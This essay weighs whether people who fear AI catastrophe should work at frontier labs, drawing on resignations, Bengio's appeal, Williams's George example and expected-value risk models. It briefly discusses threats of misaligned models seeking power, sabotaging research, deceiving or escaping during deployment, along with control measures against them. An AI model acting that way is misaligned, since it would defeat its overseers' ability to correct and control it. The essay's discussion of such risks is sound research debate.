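Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who left at the same time, had led the Superalignment team, whose job was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time before reaching a "breaking point".

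Jan Leike gave more detail about why he left OpenAI than most people who resign. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his statement that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and monitoring, but wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

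Leike's experience casts doubt on a scenario Shlegeris sometimes imagines, in which ten insiders at a careless company get 3% of its computing power. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and two of the company's most senior researchers led the team. If even they had trouble getting what they needed, ten junior employees without a public promise might get very little. On the other hand, Leike's programme was ambitious, and a small group asking only for precautions that need few resources might meet less resistance.

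Later that month, Leike joined Anthropic to continue his alignment research. He still thought someone should do this work at a frontier lab, but he objected to doing it at OpenAI. While at OpenAI, he had estimated the chance of catastrophe at 10–90%, a range that includes the estimates of nearly everyone in this debate, whether they stay or leave.

Many others moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before Leike or soon after him. Former OpenAI safety staff had founded Anthropic, and John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, followed Leike there in August 2024, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts. Coxon made the move in 2026. Leike solved the problem with OpenAI by joining a more careful company, but after four months at Anthropic, Coxon concluded that it was caught in the same race.

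People who resign in public are a small and unrepresentative group. William Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment, left OpenAI in February 2024 and at first answered "no comment" when asked why. The table below records the reasons of five people who chose to give them, and employees who left quietly may have had other reasons.

| Person | Type of work | Stated reason | Next job | One company or all? |
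|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in September 2026 | Capabilities (pretraining) | Both his employers were racing towards superintelligence, and competition would force even a careful lab to cut corners | Said he was leaving the industry | All companies in the race |
| David Robinson, left OpenAI by October 2026 | Safety reports and policy | OpenAI moved too fast to be careful, and he had no time to change that from inside | None reported when he left | Mainly OpenAI, but he wants all frontier labs to work differently |
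| Mrinank Sharma, left Anthropic in February 2026 | Safety (safeguards research) | A world in peril, and pressure to set aside what matters most | Planned to study poetry | Unclear |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in April 2024 | Governance research | He no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly around the arrival of AGI | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit | OpenAI |
| Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024 | Safety (alignment research) | OpenAI put products ahead of safety, and his team lacked computing power | Alignment research at Anthropic | OpenAI |

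## The case for refusing such jobs

Some pessimists think nobody who fears an AI catastrophe should work at any frontier lab, even to do safety research. By contrast, Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 but carried on with alignment research at Anthropic, so his objection was to one company.

### Bengio's appeal

On 8 October, a month after Jacob Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio made his appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Bengio, whose work on deep learning helped make today's models possible, addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work.

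He begins by admitting that for years he told himself that any catastrophic risk from AI was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning, which let him keep doing work he loved. When ChatGPT was released, he realized the field was much further along than he had assumed, and he decided to devote his life to reducing the danger.

Bengio argues that the companies are pushing relentlessly towards recursive self-improvement, with systems that nobody knows how to control. He says their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. Their chief executives admit the danger. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had just given speeches to the UN Security Council that Bengio found very similar to his own, and Altman said there, "We have a choice in front of us." But Bengio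 says the executives don't act like "leaders who truly believe they have a choice". He doesn't expect governments to regulate in time either, so he appeals to the researchers. He offers them an alternative in LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it that month, but he says it lacks time and people.

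Bengio's argument is milder than his headline. He says he isn't judging people who stay, and he grants that there are real reasons to stay, chiefly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He asks only that they think honestly about whether to keep contributing to work that could end in catastrophe.

Bengio rejects the two usual arguments for racing, that the United States must beat China and that each company must beat the others because only it would use the technology morally. He says neither country and none of the companies is ready to build it safely. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to win, since winning is worth little if the winner loses control of what it built. The argument is less persuasive to a safety researcher who expects the race to go on regardless and wants to make the winner's system less dangerous. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that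 many lab leaders share his concerns, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they can do good with AI only by working at the frontier.

He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening, kept their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, which Coxon called a kind of fatalism. Their attitude would be realistic rather than fatalistic if nobody is likely to stop the race, and Bengio himself doubts that governments will act in time.

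LawZero is a strong reason to leave a frontier lab if researchers can do more to reduce the risk there. Otherwise, leaving mostly takes worried people away from the models. Critics say that frontier capabilities are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Bengio's safer design may arrive too late to matter. Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more in funding, but he told Fortune that a technical solution wouldn't be enough, because someone could misuse even a safe method for political ends. A researcher who follows him has to believe that LawZero can produce a safe system in time and that companies or governments will then choose to use it.

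An April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, makes fun of a similar hope. It calls on Anthropic's worried staff to quit and found a safer lab, run by a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive, with a for-profit arm to fund expensive training. The joke is that this describes OpenAI, which safety-minded people left to found Anthropic. LawZero differs from both companies in that it has no shareholders, and Bengio says its only race is the one to avoid loss of control. But OpenAI was also a nonprofit until it needed more money than donors would give. Government funding may protect LawZero from that, unless those governments decide they are in a race themselves.

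Lab staff had answered some of this before Bengio wrote. In an online debate in 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that anyone very worried about AI should join a lab only if they expected this to reduce the risk on balance. The researcher thought their own job met that test, both because of their research and because they made the company safer in particular ways. Bengio could accept the test but would dispute the result, and he would add that people whose careers depend on the answer judge it badly.

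### Whether the research can succeed in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic about research than Bengio is. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) credits them with doing as much as almost anyone to make AI safety a recognised field. After decades of research, they came to believe it would not achieve enough in time, and turned to warning the public. Their bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the current path to superintelligence will kill everyone.

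Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons also work against Bengio's appeal. They gave up on research they were doing outside the labs, so their reasons apply to alignment research at a nonprofit nearly as much as at Anthropic. Someone they had fully convinced would probably turn down LawZero too and campaign for a halt instead.

Others with similar views apply the point directly to lab jobs. They argue that no lab has described a workable way to align AI that is smarter than people, that the leading companies spend most of their resources on making models more capable, and that one more safety researcher won't change either fact. They also say that most safety work at labs doesn't address the hard problems, and that it helps the company keep scaling or gives it an excuse to.

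The premise about the state of the research is strong, because insiders such as Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith concede it. But the lack of an adequate plan doesn't show that more research is worthless. It would be worthless only if alignment were so difficult that no amount of work possible in the time available could noticeably improve the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less believe this, but Rohin Shah disagrees and expects researchers to see problems coming and fix many of them. The question remains unsettled.

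The DeepMind researcher in the 2025 debate also identified a disagreement about politics. They didn't think alignment was so hard that every plan within current methods was doomed, and they thought a ban on superintelligence wasn't "remotely politically tractable". People who refuse lab jobs tend to disagree on both points. They point out that many policymakers express serious concern in private, that the American public largely supports regulation, and that a crisis can change politics quickly. A person could hold any combination of these views. Someone who thinks both alignment and a ban are nearly hopeless gets little guidance from either camp, and would have to judge whether their work could do more to raise the chance of solving alignment or of passing a ban.

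Safety researchers have options besides joining a lab or campaigning, though. Anyone a frontier lab would hire is probably good enough to do useful research elsewhere. Joe Benton, for instance, left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he publicly supported Coxon's account. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that he is joining the outside evaluator METR. The move lets him keep working on the problem without working for Anthropic. But METR needs the companies' cooperation to examine unreleased models, so it can't completely replace insiders.

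The remaining advantage, which Bengio concedes, is information. Some people take lab jobs partly so that they can raise the alarm if they see something terrible. Opponents reply that labs show their most sensitive work to senior staff, so a new recruit may never see it. A whistleblower also gets only one chance, because the company can move them away from anything important afterwards. This tempts them to wait for better evidence until it is too late, and there may never be one unmistakable piece of evidence to reveal. These are good objections to joining as a junior engineer mainly to raise the alarm, but much weaker objections to staying as a senior researcher who already has access and would lose it by resigning.

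### Lending the company a good name

Even useful research can do harm if it makes the company look more responsible than it is. *What just happened?* accuses people who work on alignment of helping the three leading AGI companies push hard towards AGI "under the banner of safety", and adds that this is obvious even to outside writers who have investigated the field, such as Sebastian Mallaby and Karen Hao.

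A politician who hears that a company is building something that could kill everyone will ask why it is allowed to continue. Part of the company's answer is that some of the world's most worried experts work there and are dealing with the problem. If those experts privately think that nobody is close to dealing with it, their presence gives a false impression, even if none of them says anything untrue. Critics call this "safetywashing". Some suspect that careers advisers add to it, because an organisation known for wanting to do good lends some of that reputation to any company it recommends.

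Carlsmith admits that joining Anthropic signals some approval, and says he won't consider himself obliged to defend the company's conduct. His post, which runs to several thousand words and 25 footnotes, makes clear that he doesn't think Anthropic has the problem under control. But many more people will hear that a respected thinker on AI risk has joined Anthropic than will read the post.

A lab can also add to its employees' reputations. Carlsmith suggests that a warning about misalignment from Anthropic is unusually credible because Anthropic is an industry leader. He thinks the company should choose carefully when to give such warnings, since it can use up that credibility. If he is right, a lab's standing also strengthens its employees' warnings, and Hubinger's statement that AI could kill all humans got some of its force from his job title. An employee who says nothing in public still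 improves the company's reputation by working there, but provides no such warning.

How much a lab's reputation gains from a hire depends on the person. Paul Christiano's name is worth a lot to OpenAI, but hardly any politician will think better of a company for hiring an unknown engineer. The people who could help a lab's safety team most also tend to have the most reputation to lend, so the harm and the benefit of joining rise together, and neither side in the dispute has measured either one.

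### If they all left at once

Some critics hope that if the presence of alignment researchers at the labs reassures governments, their departure would alarm policymakers. In the 2025 debate, an advocate of a global halt argued that these researchers' complicity is one of the main things that makes the race possible. If they all resigned together and said the race was insane, the advocate thought, policymakers would be much more likely to say "wait, what the heck?"

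The DeepMind researcher doubted it, because a policymaker can't easily tell what counts as alignment research. Much of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a product, is getting the model to do what people want when that is hard to specify. For example, engineers train models not to flatter users or earn reward by cheating at a task. Most people who do this work don't think much about superintelligence and wouldn't join a walkout. After the worried researchers left, a company could tell the government, without quite lying, that hundreds of its remaining staff worked on alignment.

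This is a serious objection to leaving quietly. Public resignations would be harder to explain away, because the people who left could tell reporters and legislators exactly which work had stopped. The DeepMind researcher granted that a mass resignation with public statements could have an effect as whistleblowing, but wasn't sure how much it would achieve, especially in the political climate of the time.

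The satire on the Effective Altruism Forum expresses the same doubt less politely. It is sarcastically "highly confident" that governments would take decisive action if researchers publicly quit over safety and gave chances of doom above 10%, or even around 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo had already publicly quit over safety and given an estimate of 70%, and governments had not stepped in.

Coxon's resignation provides newer, mixed evidence. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, although calls for a slowdown from the companies' chief executives also contributed. If one resignation can do that, a hundred at once might do much more. But that attention may not change policy. Axios reports that the Trump administration regards slowing down as a threat in its own right,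 because it expects China to carry on. An official who thinks this way can accept everything the departing researchers say about the danger and still refuse to pause. To change that official's mind, a walkout would have to give some reason to think China would stop too, which American resignations can't do by themselves.

Governments may respond more to accidents than to resignations. The Security Council called Bengio to brief it on the recent incidents with AI agents, and no resignation had led to such a meeting. He describes it as the Council's first meeting on a danger that no country built and none can contain alone.

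A walkout might still sway the companies, as OpenAI's staff showed when most of them threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal. No company can operate without most of its staff, but a lab could keep training models, at least for a while, if only its most worried employees left. A lab would therefore be more alarmed by a threat from its pretraining staff than by one from its alignment team, and few of those who call for a mass departure have focused on pretraining.

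If a walkout failed, the companies would continue with fewer people looking for deception and sabotage in their models, and the researchers couldn't easily get their old positions back. Critics who think this work achieves nothing see little to lose. Neel Nanda thinks safety teams get many useful measures adopted that would otherwise come late or never, and someone who agrees with him would see a walkout as risking a great deal.

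### George and the weapons laboratory

The arguments so far all concern results. Some people feel there is something wrong with helping to build a technology that could kill everyone, even if their own contribution lowers the risk on balance. The philosopher Bernard Williams described this problem in 1973 in a critique of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences overall.

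Williams imagines George, who has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and can't find a job. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid one at a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The colleague says that he isn't keen on them either, but that George's refusal won't make the laboratory go away. The job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will pursue the research more zealously. The colleague is making the offer partly because he is alarmed by the other man's zeal.

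A utilitarian would tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams objected to how obvious utilitarianism makes this answer seem. On the utilitarian view, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams thought that each person is specially responsible for their own actions. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments his life is built around, and Williams thought he couldn't be expected to drop it whenever other people's plans meant that doing so would produce better results. He called this demand an attack on George's integrity, meaning roughly the connection between what a person does and what he most deeply cares about.

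An engineer who joins a pretraining team to keep out someone less careful is in nearly the same position as George. The comparison is looser for a safety researcher like Hubinger, whose job is to find out whether models are dangerous, because George would be developing the weapons himself. Hubinger is more like a chemist who becomes the safety officer at the weapons laboratory, and George's example doesn't show whether that chemist has betrayed anything. Bengio clearly thinks the safety officer is a participant too, since he asks researchers whether they want to be "part of" the effort, not to calculate their effect on it.

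George also opposes chemical weapons under any conditions, and few pessimists oppose AI that completely. Carlsmith believes that humanity will eventually need advanced AI, or something equally capable, to come anywhere near its full potential. He is committed to its arriving safely, and he may see helping to shape Claude's character as an expression of that commitment. Anyone who appeals to integrity to argue that people like him should leave must first persuade them that their work doesn't serve what they care about, which is again an argument about the work's results.

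The stakes also matter. In a companion example, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives but will let nineteen go if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it, but not obviously right. So he accepted that enough lives could justify taking part in something terrible. A pessimist trying to prevent human extinction may feel closer to Jim than to George. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses. A researcher considering a lab job knows they would be taking part but can only guess that it would help, and the moral objection is strongest when the benefit is that speculative.

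### Would someone else do the job anyway?

George's colleague relies on replaceability, the idea that someone else will do the job if you don't. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, defended this idea in an influential 2014 paper, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He argued that many people who want to do good should take a highly paid job and give much of the money away, even if the job is morally controversial. A charity that loses an applicant can usually hire another who is nearly as good, so working there adds less than it seems to. A controversial company could also find a replacement, so most of the harm it does would happen anyway, but the donations would not. At a frontier lab, a worried employee's safety research or influence takes the place of the donations.

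The argument depends on its assumptions about the job market. Suppose the zealous chemist would do 100 units of chemical weapons research a year and George only 70. By taking the job, George seems to prevent 30 units, but the other chemist still needs work. If he goes to a second weapons laboratory and displaces someone who would have done 80 units there, the two laboratories together produce 170 units instead of 180, and George has prevented only 10. If the second laboratory creates a new post for him and keeps its existing chemist, the total rises from 180 to 250, so George has increased the world's chemical weapons research by the full 70 units he does himself.

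MacAskill's argument applies to a lab with a fixed number of posts and a long queue of equally good applicants. A lab that hires every sufficiently talented engineer it can find is closer to the last case, and a pessimist who does capabilities work there can't claim that the work would have happened anyway.

The replaceability argument also has an odd implication for people who work on both capabilities and safety. To justify taking the job, they have to be no better than a replacement at capabilities work, or they speed the company up, but clearly better at safety work, or they may as well not be there. One opponent of lab jobs accepts that many engineers might be no better than a replacement at capabilities work, but wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on "my not being too good at my job".

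A more radical reply is that refusal should be a collective decision. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* considers whether labs would simply fill the posts with people from outside effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to. It compares refusal to a protest, which works better when many people turn up, and asks what would happen if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending jobs at the labs and said openly that the labs had broken their side of the bargain.

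Replacements are harder to find when many people refuse together, so collective refusal does answer MacAskill where skills are scarce. But the people most likely to join a boycott are already worried about catastrophe, so the labs would be left with about as many ambitious engineers as before and fewer applicants who wanted to slow them down. A boycott would do more good if it spread to people who have never thought much about catastrophe, but a recommendation from 80,000 Hours was probably never why they applied.

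### Acting as you would want others to act

In his footnotes, Carlsmith separates whether joining a harmful institution has good results from whether it is permissible, since some duty might forbid it whatever the results. He relies on his intuition that some people he knows are right to work at AI companies, and doesn't try to settle the question in general. If that intuition is reliable, he says, the case against working at Anthropic needs more than the claims that it does more harm than good and that nobody should work at places that do.

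That modest conclusion is sound, because a single justified exception is enough to refute a rule that allows none. But it doesn't tell anyone else whether they are an exception. He was also about to join these colleagues, which gave him a motive to approve of their choice, and he acknowledges that one should adjust for bias in such cases.

He also considers a more unusual objection from decision theory. Suppose the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma reason in exactly the same way. Then both will make the same decision, so each is choosing between a world where both race and a world where both stop. Some philosophers conclude that you should act as you would want everyone who reasons like you to act, even if your choice has no causal influence on theirs. If every careful person at every lab concludes by the same reasoning that "it's happening anyway", perhaps each of them should leave.

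Carlsmith takes this kind of theory seriously but replies that rivals who would race regardless aren't linked to Anthropic in the way the theory requires. He adds that one could instead follow the policy these rivals would adopt if they were wiser, but this seems to him a less natural place to start.

His reply works for a company whose most reckless rival really would race regardless. It shows that the company isn't required to stop alone, but stopping alone could still help, since a race with fewer companies might be slower. The reply also relies on what rivals say they will do, and a company that expects others to race has a strong reason to announce that it will race too.

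The reply is harder to apply to individual researchers, because their decisions may be much more closely linked than their companies' decisions. Many of them worry about the same dangers and have read the same arguments for staying. One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote in 2025 that they would probably quit "for decision theory reasons" if large fractions of people at other labs felt as they did. The employee stayed because they didn't believe any sizeable group elsewhere was reasoning that way.

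The July 2026 letter is the best test of that belief so far, and the result is ambiguous. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed it, but they were a small minority of the staff and agreed to much less than quitting. Even if researchers' decisions are strongly linked, whether that supports quitting depends on their job. If pretraining engineers at every lab reason alike, each has a stronger reason to quit, because many others would quit too and slow the race. But a safety researcher who quits when others in the field reason the same way is in effect choosing for every lab to lose its safety team and keep its engineers.

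## Whether the reasons survive the risk estimates

Researchers who think their decisions are linked still can't tell which way to decide until they know whether their work lowers the risk. Some outsiders think it obviously doesn't. Wilkins (2026) asks in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* why people who believe their company could wipe out humanity don't "spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls". He compares Paul Christiano to a version of the engineer in *Terminator 2* who learns that his work will destroy humanity and keeps going to the office.

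But a large danger is only a reason to do whatever reduces it most. It doesn't tell Christiano whether that means sitting on OpenAI's board, resigning from it or attacking the wiring. (The last would probably get him replaced by someone less worried.)

### What a job has to achieve

Leaving aside moral objections to taking part at all, a lab job is worth taking only if

risk the work removes > risk the work adds + risk the person could remove in the best alternative

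The work might add risk by making the company's models more capable, or by making the company look more responsible than it is. The best alternative might be a nonprofit, a government post or a campaign for a treaty. A person's total catastrophe estimate enters this comparison mainly through the first term, which is roughly

risk removed = total risk × share the work could address × chance it succeeds × the person's share of the success

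Take a safety researcher who puts the total risk at 15%. Suppose that the research could address a third of this, has a 10% chance of succeeding, and would owe 1% of its success to this one person. These inputs are only illustrative:

15% × 1/3 × 10% × 1% = 0.005 percentage points

The research could remove 5 of the 15 percentage points of risk. It has a 10% chance of success, so the expected reduction is half a point, and the researcher accounts for a hundredth of that. If a catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the job would avert 400,000 deaths in expectation.

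The expected benefit of taking the job would vanish if the same person's work also raised the total risk by 0.005 percentage points, from 15% to 15.005%, a change too small for anyone to measure. The 1% must also be what the project would lose without this person. If the company would otherwise have hired someone 90% as good, the researcher's real share is 0.1%, and the expected number of deaths averted falls to 40,000.

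A higher estimate of the risk increases the benefit of the job but often increases the harm as well. In the example, the researcher removes one part in 3,000 of the total risk. If speeding up the company adds more than that, the job does harm on balance, whether the total risk is 2%, 15% or 50%. A high estimate is a good reason to work on AI risk instead of, say, malaria. It helps much less in choosing between Anthropic, a nonprofit and a treaty campaign, because it raises the value of reducing AI risk through all three.

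### Earlier attempts at the calculation

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures careers by how many "microdooms" they avert, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, or about 8,000 lives. The example above comes to 50 microdooms, close to the 49 that one of the post's models gives for an additional safety career. That model assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points and that each new person adds less than the last. A simpler model, in which growth from 350 people to 10,000 cuts the risk by 10 points, gives only 10 microdooms.

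The estimates of 49 and 50 don't support each other, because someone chose the inputs to both. The post's third model assumes that the existing 350 people already cut the risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the benefit. The average person then averts 286 microdooms, but the median person averts only 31, and even someone at the 90th percentile is below the average. A recruit who predicts their own effect from the field's average will probably be far too optimistic.

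In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a first-year university student, tried to find the minimum value of a career in AI safety. He assumed that each doubling of cumulative safety research cuts the risk by 5%, and that 30% of a new researcher's contribution wouldn't have happened otherwise. He called the 30% figure a judgement call and had little more support for the 5%. He also seriously misstated the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, giving it as 0.75% when the group's 2022 estimate was 25%.

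Correcting the total by a factor of more than 30 would make the career look much better, but the career could not have looked harmful under this model, which didn't allow for safety research that raises the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the hard part is "having the sign of your impact be positive". In his view, even worthless research does harm because it distracts people. Michael Dickens, another reader, thought much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell. He advised people not to start a career in the field unless they could explain how that happened and how they would avoid repeating it.

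Even a small doubt about whether the work lowers or raises the risk can greatly reduce its expected benefit. One reader pointed Hazem to a model that assumes, by default, a 70% chance that a small alignment project does good if it has any effect. If the researcher in the example has a 70% chance of lowering the risk by 0.005 points and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit falls to 0.002 points, and if the chances are equal, it falls to zero.

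### Careless companies or an intractable problem

Two researchers can both put the risk at 15% for different reasons. One thinks that workable safety methods exist or are within reach, but that hurried companies won't use them. The other thinks nobody will find adequate methods in time, however careful the companies are. If the other inputs from the first example stay the same, but the first researcher puts the chance of success at 30% and the second at 1%, the job lowers the risk by 0.015 points on the first researcher's estimate and by 0.0005 on the second's. If the job also adds 0.002 points by helping the company move faster, the first researcher has a good reason to take it and the second should refuse.

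The research's chance of success also tends to fall as the total estimate rises, because one of the main reasons for a very high estimate is a belief that alignment is nearly hopeless. Someone who puts the total at 90% might give the research a 0.5% chance of success. The research would then remove 0.0015 points, less than a third of the original figure, even though the danger is six times as great.

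Evan Hubinger rates the difficulty of alignment in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale, which runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo moon programme, to P versus NP, a famously deep question in computer science. Hubinger thinks that if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, alignment is no harder than building a steam engine and they can manage it. But he thinks it could well be as hard as Apollo, though he is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

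This is roughly what a pessimist needs to believe to justify doing alignment research. If the problem is trivial, the company will probably solve it anyway, and if it is at the hardest end of the scale, one more researcher will hardly change the odds. Talent and money can help solve an Apollo-sized problem, though it also takes time. One critic of Hubinger's essay argues that developers and governments would fail even at the easy end unless they took the risk of extinction more seriously. If so, a problem that is easy in principle could still be very dangerous, and people who push for precautions inside a company would be especially valuable.

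In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris says that people discussing formal safety cases usually have in mind a standard of less than a 1% chance that a developer's AIs escape during their first year of deployment. He doesn't expect companies to meet this standard under competitive pressure. Someone who thinks a patient developer could meet it, but who still gives a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe, is pessimistic mostly because they expect developers to rush.

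Precautions are more valuable at a careless company, but such a company is less likely to adopt them. Readers of *Ten people on the inside* suggested several ways a company could frustrate its safety staff. It might keep them away from the teams doing dangerous work, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, on the grounds that they cause trouble. It might also use AI to run its most advanced project with only a tiny, trusted group. That would be easiest once AI could do most of the research, which is when many pessimists expect the danger to be greatest.

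If alignment is intractable, alignment research loses most of its direct value, but it can still provide a warning. Hubinger wants more work on "model organisms", models that researchers train to be misaligned so that they can study the result. He says this work can help convince the rest of the world that the hard problems are real, even when it doesn't lead to a solution.

Suppose that a lasting halt would remove 80% of a 15% risk, and that evidence from safety researchers at the labs makes such a halt 2 percentage points more likely. A researcher who supplied a hundredth of that evidence would reduce the risk by 0.0024 percentage points. That is nearly five times what the same person could achieve by direct work with a 1% chance of success. But the researcher would have to be free to publish the evidence, and would need to compare this reduction with what they could achieve by campaigning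 directly for a halt.

Oversight doesn't depend on solving alignment either, because a director can help slow a company down without knowing how to make its models safe. The benefit might be small, though, if rivals didn't slow down too. Technical precautions depend partly on solving alignment. Hubinger recommends "control", which means making it hard for a misaligned model to sabotage the company's research. He calls it a second layer of defence and expects it to work only for a limited range of capabilities, so it gives researchers more time, but they still have to solve alignment.

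### Carlsmith, Hubinger and Christiano

Joe Carlsmith gives a double-digit estimate of the total risk but no figures for his own work. Suppose the total risk is 15%, better wording in Claude's constitution could address a tenth of it, and the chance of success is 10%. Because few people write the document, Carlsmith's share might be as high as 10%. He would then reduce the risk by 0.015 percentage points, three times as much as the safety researcher in the first example, despite working on a smaller part of the problem.

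This holds only if Anthropic couldn't have found someone nearly as good. If it could have found someone 90% as good, his contribution falls to 0.0015 points. His argument therefore depends heavily on his claim to be especially well suited to the job.

Carlsmith must think there is a reasonable chance that models will obey their constitution, or believe that its wording makes this more likely.

Carlsmith also has to believe that his work adds little to the AI race, although giving Claude a better character could make it more attractive to customers. He thinks some people in AI safety have been "overly purist" about research that might speed up capabilities, but he sees arguments on both sides.

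Hubinger's essay gives some idea of how much of the risk a safety researcher could address. He describes three ways in which training could produce a dangerously misaligned model, and gives each a chance of becoming a catastrophic problem:

- training on text alone, before any training by reward: 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024
- reward training that accidentally brings out a misaligned "persona" the model has learned: 10–15% in early 2024
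- extensive reward training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, which favours agents that seek power and resources: 20–25% in early 2024

He still considers the last of these the most concerning. The midpoints add up to 38, with the personas making up about a third and the long tasks nearly 60%. A method that catches only bad personas could therefore address about a third of this risk. These shares are very approximate because the threats overlap and two of the figures are old, but they show why a researcher's choice of problem matters as well as the choice of employer.

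Hubinger must also believe that alignment methods will improve fast enough. He thinks today's models are fairly well aligned, but he takes little comfort from this because people can still check what they do. Jan Leike describes present work as alignment "on easy mode" in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Samuel Marks's team at Anthropic works on the hard version, overseeing systems that people can no longer check directly. Since nobody has tried such methods on a model much smarter than people, neither Marks nor Hubinger can infer their chance of success from how well current models behave.

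Hubinger supports handing alignment research over to AIs once they are good enough, but he gives several reasons why people must work on the hard parts first. Researchers have to align the AIs that do the research and be able to judge the results, and people will probably still have a lot to do when the hard problems arrive. There might also be too little time at the end if the labs are "locked in a race". If Anthropic, his employer, makes its competitors move faster, he has less time and his research is less likely to succeed.

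Christiano's case depends least on anyone solving alignment. In his Hinton Lectures he said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make an AI takeover "something like a coin flip". His estimates of what will happen are much lower, which suggests that he expects delay and precautions to make a large difference, although he gave no date for the coin flip. Wilkins also quotes him as saying there is "maybe 20 percent" chance that, within a year, misaligned AI stops people from living normally. This estimate includes collateral damage as well as death and enslavement, so it covers more than a takeover.

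If Christiano's presence on the board removes 0.02 points of risk, as in the earlier example, he does four times as much good as the safety researcher. But suppose his reputation also reassured lawmakers and made a strict AI law 1 percentage point less likely. If that law would have cut the risk by 2 points, the lower chance of passing it would add 0.02 points of risk and cancel the benefit. He therefore needs to believe that his advice reduces risk by more than his reputation increases it.

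He also needs the safety committee to hear bad news. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the committee a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety staff. They were concerned that the way the company handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have a grievance, but if they are right, Christiano will find it harder to learn what he needs to know.

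### When a careful lab should stay in the race

The race argument needs a different calculation because it is about the whole company. Say that a lab "wins" if it is the first to build superintelligence, and let

- *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a rival wins
- *l* be the risk if the careful lab wins
- *w* be how much staying raises the careful lab's chance of winning
- *c* be the risk that its presence adds by making the race faster

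With probability *w*, staying in the race replaces a risk of *r* with a risk of *l*. This lowers the total by *w*(*r* − *l*), at a cost of *c*, so staying helps only if

*w*(*r* − *l*) > *c*

Suppose that *r* is 20%, *l* is 15% and *w* is 0.3. Then *w* × (*r* − *l*) is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 percentage points. If the faster race adds one point, staying lowers the risk by half a point, but if it adds two, staying raises the risk by half a point.

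The argument depends on the gap between *r* and *l*, not on how high they are. For someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, the gap is zero and the argument fails, however good the lab's intentions. With *r* at 90% and *l* at 88%, *c* would have to stay below 0.6 percentage points for the argument to hold. Dario Amodei's estimate of 25% is a single figure for the whole world, so it doesn't show how much safer he thinks an Anthropic victory would be.

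Carlsmith expects every company on course to build superintelligence, including Anthropic, to gamble on luck and help from AIs, or to do something worse, so he sees the gap as one between a bad gamble and a worse one. If Jacob Coxon is right that competition will make careful labs cut corners, the gap will also shrink as the race gets closer. With *l* at 18%, the limit on *c* falls from 1.5 to 0.6 points.

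The gap also depends on which rival the lab would displace, so comparing the lab only with its worst competitor overstates the case for staying. If half of Anthropic's additional chance of winning came from displacing a reckless company and half from displacing one as careful as Anthropic, *r* would average 17.5% and the limit would fall to 0.75 points.

Christiano's coin flip suggests that *c* could be large. Suppose that the fastest path carries a 50% risk and a slower, more careful one 15%. If a lab's presence moved the world a twentieth of the way from the slow path to the fast one, it would add 1.75 percentage points of risk, more than the 1.5-point limit.

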